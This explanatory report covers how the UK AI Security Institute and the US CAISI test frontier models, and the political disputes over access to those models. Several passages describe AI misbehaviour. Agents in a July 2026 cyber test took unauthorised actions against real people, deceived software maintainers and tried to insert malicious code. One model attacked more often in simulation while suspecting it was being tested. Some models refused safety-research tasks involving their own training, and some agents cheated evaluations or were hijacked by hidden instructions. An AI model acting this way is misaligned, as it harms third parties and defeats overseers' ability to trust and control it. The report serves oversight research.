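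Such a test fails if the model behaves well because it realises it is being tested. AISI therefore took ordinary jobs that its own staff had given to Claude, ran them through the simulation, and asked the models to tell the results from records of real use, which they could not do reliably. But the models could still often tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges, because the content of the tasks revealed that they were tests.

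AISI found no sabotage, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused some of the research tasks, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, because the person who set the task knows the model has not done it. AISI also warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that this test might miss such sabotage.

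### The incident of July 2026

Eight months later, AISI saw serious misbehaviour in a test that was not about alignment. The test compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

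UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers, one of whom caught the code and rejected it. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

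AISI's own decisions contributed to the incident. Some of its faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the incident, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

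AISI had designed the cyber test to measure what a human attacker could do with these models, but the test revealed a risk of loss of control. No human attacker was involved in the incident, and the agents were trying to complete the task AISI had given them. A week earlier, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI soon used the discovery to build a new test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. This time AISI simulated the internet too, so the model could not reach anybody real. AISI gave Astra a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

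When the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it carried out unauthorised attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500 runs. AISI later reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these figures are weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI released the model. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting. A model that makes this mistake could attack real software.

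AISI also repeated its safety-research sabotage test on Astra. It found no sabotage and very few refusals, but warned that the two tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour.

The events from July to September are a good reason to give testers some freedom in how they work. If AISI had only counted solved challenges, it might have missed the behaviour. But a hacking exercise can reveal only the kinds of misbehaviour that the agent has an opportunity to commit. An agent with internet access and a difficult task has many chances to break rules or deceive people. Repeating the exercise would teach AISI nothing about discrimination, such as whether the agent gives poor teenagers worse careers advice, because the agent has no reason to give careers advice during the task.

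### Societal studies outside the tests

AISI has continued to study how AI affects people and institutions. Its approach to societal resilience, published in mid-2025, concerned the risks of AI in "real-world applications". It listed societal impacts among its "security-critical domains" in the trends report, so the institute evidently found room for them under its new name. UK AISI's list of publications, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, includes six studies that bear on the wider harms:

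- **Political information, September 2025:** a large study of how people use AI to find political information, and whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.
- **Persuasion, December 2025:** large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive, published in the journal *Science*.
- **Workplace productivity, February 2026:** a pilot study, alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI helps people with tasks at work.
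- **Fraud, early 2026:** a method for measuring how much text-based models could help criminals in three fraud and cyber-crime scenarios.
- **Sycophancy, April 2026:** a study of how the wording of a user's message affects a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.
- **Disclosure of identity, June 2026:** a set of tests, called RealityTest, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

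AISI did not mention early access to a model when it announced these studies, and none of them appears in the published pre-deployment tests. The study of political information concerned existing use, so it must have looked largely at products that people already had. It is unclear from the announcements whether the other five studies used only released models. AISI may have used one of the methods on an unreleased model without saying so, as it does with much of its biology work, but it would have less reason for secrecy here, since it published the persuasion research in a scientific journal.

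The case for testing before release is strongest for persuasion and fraud. AISI's mandate covers both, so it would not explain leaving either out of pre-deployment tests. The government listed persuasion among the dual-use capabilities in 2023, and AISI discussed it in the trends report alongside cyber, chemistry and biology as a domain "critical to security and innovation". Fraud is part of the work on criminal misuse that Kyle announced, and an international exercise in testing AI agents also covered it in July 2025.

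Time may be a better explanation for persuasion, since persuasion experiments, like AISI's randomised trials on emotional dependence, need many volunteers. The fraud method and RealityTest should be much easier to fit in. AISI describes the fraud method as "scalable", and evaluators can ask a new model the RealityTest questions as soon as they have it.

None of the six studies is about bias, and the institute's publication list includes no new study of discrimination since the summit demonstrations of 2023. The institute has the skills for such a study, since its team can measure whether a chatbot changes people's political opinions.

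## Britain's agreements with developers

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it can test one for bias before release only if the developer agrees. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The terms on which AISI tests their models seem to be in separate arrangements, which are not public.

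### The three published memoranda

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), agreed memoranda with three developers in 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came out on the day Peter Kyle renamed the institute. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Each document is mostly about using AI in public services, science or business, and has a sentence or a short section on AISI's work.

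| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Subjects of the work with AISI | Capabilities and security risks | Capabilities and security risks, possibly safeguards | Capabilities, security risks, economic effects, safety, societal resilience |
| Access promised to AISI | None | None | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
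| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding? | No | No | No |

In the Anthropic memorandum, DSIT and the company agree to continue their research on AI capabilities and security risks through AISI, and to work together to reduce those risks. They mention privacy only as a principle for the online government services they hope to improve. Anthropic's Economic Index, a dataset on how people use its models, would help the government understand AI's effects on the economy, but it describes models that have already been released.

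DSIT and OpenAI say they "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, but they list specific measures only as things this "may include". These are a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, joint safety research, and safeguards to "protect the public and uphold democratic values". Read generously, this could cover testing whether a chatbot misleads voters, but OpenAI does not promise to give AISI a model to test.

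Only Google DeepMind promised access, and the memorandum does not define "priority technical access". AISI might get a model weeks before its release or on the same day, with its safeguards on or off. The memorandum pairs this access with joint research on "AI safety, security and societal resilience", so AISI could cite it if it wanted an early model for a study of persuasion. On economic effects, Google DeepMind agreed only to exchange information with AISI, which it could do by sharing figures on how customers use its products, without AISI testing anything.

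DSIT and Google DeepMind also agreed not to process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. This would affect any study of emotional dependence, because lonely people's conversations with a chatbot are highly personal. AISI could recruit its own volunteers, but it would probably need such an agreement before studying the company's trial users.

The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should last until about the end of 2028. It is not legally binding, so the company could stop giving access at any time without breaking the law. The two sides said they intended no conflict of interest in future government purchasing, but they did not address the conflict that worried Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, between testing a company's models and working closely with the company.

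None of the three memoranda mentions testing a model before its release. They do not mention bias, discrimination or emotional dependence, but they do not mention biological or chemical weapons either. The parties did not define "security risks", which could cover a great deal. The memoranda therefore cannot explain why AISI tests models for hacking skills and not for bias. AISI's mandate partly explains this choice, and the private arrangements may explain more.

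### The unpublished testing arrangements

AISI was testing models before any of these memoranda existed. It examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their releases in 2024, when the government had no published memorandum with Anthropic or OpenAI. DSIT referred to an "existing partnership" between OpenAI and AISI. AISI apparently has another document with Google DeepMind as well, since it advertises a "new research MOU" with the company on its home page. It also has an agreement with Microsoft.

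Neither AISI nor any developer appears to have published a testing arrangement between them, and there is no sign that anyone has obtained one under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from public bodies. A request might well fail, because officials can withhold information if releasing it would harm national security or a company's commercial interests.

Some of these arrangements may be legally binding. All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they do not affect any contract between the parties. One obvious possibility is a confidentiality contract, which could stop AISI from publishing a result even if it did not oblige the company to provide its next model.

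A testing arrangement would need to set out which version of the model AISI receives, for how long, and with which safeguards, and it might also set out what AISI may test for. If it lists the permitted tests, AISI would have to negotiate before adding a new one. With general access, a researcher could put the career-advice questions to an unreleased model in an afternoon without asking anyone outside the institute. Outsiders cannot tell which of these the actual arrangements more closely resemble, and this matters more for bias testing than anything in the public memoranda.

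### How a developer can narrow the tests

Suppose AISI asks to test a company's next model for bias. The company can refuse, and AISI has nowhere to appeal. The company can also agree but deliver the model three days before launch, when AISI's staff are busy with cyber tests, or offer only the version that the public will get.

How much AISI loses from weaker access depends on the harm it is testing for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block some tasks in biology and cyber security. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. A tester with only Fable 5.1 would learn little about how much the model could help an attacker who got past the safeguards. But the same tester could ask Fable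 5.1 for careers advice and see roughly what a teenager would see. AISI can therefore test for bias with weaker access, provided it gets that access before the release.

Developers also gain more from security tests than from bias tests. AISI's secret knowledge of weapons and attackers can help a developer strengthen its safeguards. AISI has no such advantage in testing for bias, and an embarrassing result could end up in the newspapers. A developer can also say that it already does this testing. Anthropic reported testing Mythos 5.1 for bias and for effects on users' wellbeing, with mixed results compared with the previous model. This shows that such tests are possible before release, but it also gives AISI a reason to leave them to the company, since AISI prefers work that others are not already doing.

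AISI may also decide not to request a test that a developer might resist. It needs the same companies' cooperation on the next model, and a dispute over a bias test could leave less time for a cyber test that ministers care about more. There is no public evidence that AISI has dropped a test for this reason, but doing so would be sensible for an institute that had just seen how easily it could lose access to a whole model.

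### The models withheld in September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar American organisations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's explanation was that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to others.

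Three weeks later the same thing threatened to happen with ordinary commercial models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

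A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have shared the model before the White House objected, or the policy may have been looser than the official suggested. It is also unclear how much choice Anthropic had over Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the company restricted access because of the White House's order. In June, Kelly recalled, the American government had gone further and temporarily banned foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

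The White House withdrew its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a report in the Telegraph that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this, according to Butcher. The companies were allowed to share their models with AISI but were not required to. The interruption had lasted longer than the 17 days between the two reports, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 from the beginning of September.

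All of these cases concern whole models. No developer in them allowed AISI to run some tests, such as for cyber-attack, but refused others, such as for bias or persuasion. That is weak evidence that such refusals never happen, because a company would probably refuse by private email, and AISI has no duty to report the refusal. The known cases show that a foreign government, as well as a developer, can restrict the institute's tests. The testing AISI lost in September was mainly security testing.

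### Proposals for a legal power

When the trouble over access arose, the government was already struggling to agree on how far regulation should go and which risks it should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Most of the proposals that followed would affect whether AISI gets access to a model, but few would change which risks it tests for.

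*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anybody will act when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models.

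A power of this kind would guarantee AISI access to models without changing its mandate. AISI could demand Mythos 5.1 and then run the same cyber and biology tests as before. However, the power would indirectly affect what AISI could test. If a developer could no longer refuse, AISI would need only its own managers' approval to add a bias test, and their decision would still depend on what ministers had told them to work on.

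Another of the ten gaps the committee identified bears more directly on which risks are tested. Britain has not defined which harms from AI are acceptable, or at what level a risk becomes too great. The committee wants the government to make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. If ministers defined an unacceptable level of discrimination, it would be harder to argue that bias was too political for a public body to judge. But they would write the present priorities into law if they set thresholds only for weapons and loss of control.

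The committee also found that developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release, that nobody independently verifies their claims, and that the government cannot stop a dangerous launch. New rules on these points could cover any harm Parliament chose to name. The committee separately suggested a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies, which might help people already harmed by a biased chatbot.

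Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a narrower law, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to Jones, he was due to present it in September. Under the bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, nobody in Britain could build superintelligent AI, and the government would have to track and limit systems that might lead to it. Officials would then have to measure how close a model was to superintelligence, so the bill might well lead to more testing for loss of control, though not obviously for the other harms.

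The government's measures of October were more modest. Butcher reported that Narayan planned to say in a speech on 12 October that AI companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. Eight months earlier, Narayan had seen no need to reform AISI to improve its access. But the measures he planned to announce would mostly defend Britain against attacks. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies that run critical national infrastructure to report more security breaches involving AI. The government would use frontier models to protect its own departments, and the National Cyber Security Centre would give businesses more help. None of these measures would guarantee AISI access to a model or add a domain to its tests. AISI could use the breach reports to choose which attacks to imitate, but only within cyber security, which it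 already tests most.

On 30 November the office of the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors had written the day before. It also published Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) that day. The Liaison Committee is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. Neither letter gave AISI a legal power, and within a week a senior minister had argued against giving it one.

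Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a new law could cut Britain off from the most advanced models. He did not want the law to require independent testing before release, and he thought no country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American models. Days earlier the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

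Reynolds's fear is reasonable. Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, which could launch their products in Britain late or not at all. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law would give a reluctant company a commercial reason to cooperate, but it would be much less useful against the White House. If the White House told Anthropic to withhold a model from AISI and British law required the company to submit it, Anthropic would probably obey the White House and keep the model out of Britain.

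On the other hand, AISI lost access in September even though it had no legal powers. A quiet approach to Washington may have helped to restore it. The choice therefore depends on whether companies are more likely to stop serving British customers because of a law than to stop cooperating without one, and there is little evidence about that yet.

An international agreement would avoid part of the problem, because companies could not escape the rules by favouring another country. Butcher reported that Burnham promised at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common safety standards. Such standards could widen the tests if they covered discrimination or psychological harm, but countries would probably find it easier to agree on weapons risks.

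Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested another way for AISI to depend less on companies, arguing that it had a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers. AISI doesn't need anyone's permission to study released models, so it could research bias or emotional dependence in products that people already use.

### AISI after the end of its parent department

Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that Burnham had abolished DSIT by September 2026, and that ministers admitted parts of it still had nowhere to go. AISI's place in the new arrangement is not entirely clear. At the end of November its website still described it as part of DSIT, but in practice it seems to have come under the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the government's work. Jones reported that the Cabinet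 Office answered questions about AISI when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

The change probably makes little difference to the memoranda. DSIT acted on behalf of the Crown in the memorandum with Google DeepMind, so another department can presumably take its place. There were also no legal obligations to transfer. A move to the Cabinet Office could bring AISI closer to the officials who plan for national emergencies, which would fit the institute's present priorities.

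The loss of DSIT matters more for bias. Kyle had left the subject to other parts of the department, which may have moved to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade or may still have been unassigned in September. Until the government says which minister is now responsible for bias, AISI has no obvious partner for planning a bias test, even if a developer would allow one.

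## The American mandate and its tests of Chinese models

When Peter Kyle narrowed the British institute's work, he had to remove bias from a published list of things to test, but the American government had no such list. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed its institute and gave it a mandate built around national security and competition with China. Seven weeks later the White House added a test for political slant in a model's answers, which it requested only for Chinese models. British ministers have avoided such a test.

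### The statement of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement (US Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

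The department gave CAISI six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security.
3. Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
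4. Look for security weaknesses, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.
5. Work with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, on methods and tests.
6. Represent American interests abroad, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The sixth task is unusual for a public tester, because it requires CAISI to look after the interests of companies whose products it tests.

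The change looked small at the time. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute's main role appeared to be "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission.

They were mostly right about the testing, since the institute's published tests of 2024 had not covered social harms either. Before it was renamed, the institute also formed a taskforce on AI and national security with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

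As in Britain, the promises changed more than the tests. The six tasks omit the "known impacts" mentioned in the 2023 announcement and do not include the full spectrum of risks that Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had promised to cover.

### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. More than a dozen of the plan's recommendations to federal agencies name CAISI, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

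In its plan, the White House added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the biosecurity and chemical weapons risks that Lutnick had mentioned. It told CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for all these risks and for cyber-attack, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

It also asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". The June statement had covered foreign influence in general terms, but this request required CAISI to assess models' answers to political questions, which means someone has to decide which answers are wrong.

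Other recommendations relate more closely to loss of control. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, was to start a programme with CAISI on how models work internally, systems for controlling AI, and resistance to attack. The White House reasoned that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The technology developed in this programme could give CAISI better tools for testing whether people can control a model, but the White House did not ask CAISI to run such tests before release.

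On discrimination, the White House moved in the opposite direction, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The institute had published no tests for bias, so the instruction did not end any. But the institute's job on discrimination in 2023 was to write guidance, and in 2025 the White House wanted NIST's guidance to cover the subject less.

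### The second renaming

CAISI's official name has included "Super Intelligence" since autumn 2026. NIST had begun using the new term by 30 September 2026, when it last modified a general topic page titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

In late November, NIST still listed the same six tasks on the centre's page. It had replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout, so the centre now evaluates "SI capabilities" and makes agreements with "SI developers". It had also replaced two references to the Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of NIST's other AI work, with "NIST staff". The sentence about cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons was otherwise unchanged.

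The new term, "super intelligence," seems to be another word for AI, and the second renaming has not visibly changed what CAISI tests. The term usually means AI far more capable than people, so taken literally it would narrow the mandate a great deal. CAISI could then ignore a companion chatbot running on a modest model, and also most of the models it has tested. NIST evidently doesn't mean this, because the same page features CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed about half a year behind the American leaders.

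### What "demonstrable" excludes

In its national-security evaluations, CAISI must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable", which can mean at least two things.

It probably doesn't mean that the harm must already have happened. Biosecurity is one of the department's examples, though discrimination by software has a much longer record than biological attacks planned with a chatbot. The White House also wrote in the Action Plan that powerful models may pose "novel national security risks in the near future". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised this passage for recognising the possibility. CAISI could hardly look for new risks if it had to wait for each of them to cause damage.

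"Demonstrable" more likely means that a tester can show the risk in an experiment. Hacking fits well, since a model either breaks into the target computer or fails. The British institute's career-advice study also fits, because it measured how much the advice depended on the parents' money. Emotional dependence is harder to show, but a trial with volunteers could show it. The word by itself therefore does not exclude the social harms.

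The start of the sentence excludes them because it limits the evaluations to "capabilities that may pose risks to national security". The three examples therefore illustrate threats to national security, not AI risks in general. "Such as" allows CAISI to add other threats of that kind without a new instruction. For example, it could study whether an American model can write effective propaganda for a foreign government. It would have trouble justifying a study of lonely users or biased careers advice, however convincing the demonstration.

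Loss of control is less clearly a national-security risk. In June 2025 a sceptical official could have dismissed it as speculation. That became harder after July 2026, when an agent in AISI's cyber tests attacked real software projects without being asked to, which plausibly threatens national security.

The word "capabilities" in the mandate still leaves some doubt about what CAISI can test. It can test whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer, which is plainly a capability. But whether a model would sabotage its owners' research depends on how it tends to behave, and a cautious lawyer might say that the mandate does not cover this. CAISI's staff do study some misbehaviour, and NIST's page for the centre features their research on agents that cheat in evaluations. However, cheating matters to any tester because it makes the scores unreliable.

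In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its advisers that CAISI had five focus areas: the adoption of AI in the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The list omits harm to users and loss of control, but it also omits biological weapons, so it is too general to prove that CAISI ignores a particular risk. It does show how much of the centre's attention goes to competition and adoption.

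### The consortium's new purpose

The institute also had a consortium of outside organisations that helped develop measurement methods. The press reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed terms about safety and fairness from the agreement that members sign. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. This fits the March reports but does not confirm which words NIST deleted.

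NIST's public notices show a similar change in the purpose of its AI consortium. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) gives the purpose as supporting "safe and trustworthy" AI. *AI Consortium FAQs*, written after a reorganisation in 2026, gives it as promoting the development and use of AI. NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and said that it would focus on innovation and adoption. MeriTalk reported that existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

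The consortium still works on bias. According to FedScoop, one of its six new task groups deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another with chemical and biological security. The bias group might well develop a method that CAISI could use on an unreleased model, but CAISI would need a reason to use it and the developer's agreement.

### Why the first joint benchmark was about chemistry

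DualChem, a set of test questions published on 28 October 2026, is an unusually clear example of officials choosing which area of risk to test. CAISI developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

Scale asked the government which national-security area to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Because Scale asked only about national security, officials did not have to rule out bias or emotional dependence.

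The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and methods of synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous. Someone who asks how to synthesise a protein might want to make a useful material or a dangerous one, and the steps may be the same. Earlier tests mostly asked for something plainly harmful, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse.

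Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about 50% correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Knowledge that helps a chemistry student could also help someone cause harm, so Scale examined how well the models assessed risk. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for an answer, it usually gave the answer.

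The researchers did not find that models answered more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, or refused more often when the benefit was low and the risk high. They had expected both patterns. A developer could respond before a launch by training its model to weigh benefit against risk. But the test does not show whether a novice could make a weapon with the answers, because answering a question correctly is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

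Scale kept the questions private because developers might otherwise train their models on them. Fenkell said the company could build similar tests "across any domains that they care about". An official could choose bias as one of those domains.

### Five assessments of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public tests are of Chinese models. From September 2025 to July 2026 it published five assessments, the last jointly with AISI. Each model was either open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, or about to be released that way.

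| Published | Chinese model | American models named for comparison | What CAISI measured | Political content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Capability, cost, security, safeguards, adoption | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Capability, adoption | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost | None reported |
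| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mainly GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 | Capability, security, safeguards | None reported |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, as a group | Cyber | None reported |

CAISI runs pre-deployment tests with American developers, but the Chinese models were not tested this way. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers, without needing the developer's help. The testing of Kimi K3 came closest to a test before release. Its developer, Moonshot AI, began offering the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results between those dates, before anybody could download a copy that Moonshot could not take back. Neither institute had any power over Moonshot, so they could only warn people.

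Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then "languished" inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Capability and cost

In the first assessment, CAISI tested the DeepSeek and American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. Lutnick said in the announcement that the report showed American AI "dominates".

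CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the best Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It outscored GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

CAISI combined DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on many benchmarks into one score, using a method designed for school examinations, with models in place of pupils and tasks in place of questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results, then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

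DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months, but they came from tests DeepSeek had selected. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of the questions were not public.

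By the same method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber-attack it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Both results agree with the lag that AISI reported in the same month. The gap was still wide on the hardest cyber tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

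Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading models. In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the best models reached it on 20 of 41 tasks on average. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results as preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run.

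CAISI has published cost comparisons that favor Chinese models as well as ones that favor American models. This suggests that it did not simply make Chinese models look bad, although its orders to promote American AI give it a motive to do so. In September 2025 it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 it had reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

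### Security and safeguards

CAISI also tested how vulnerable the models were to agent hijacking, in which an attacker turns an agent against its user by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

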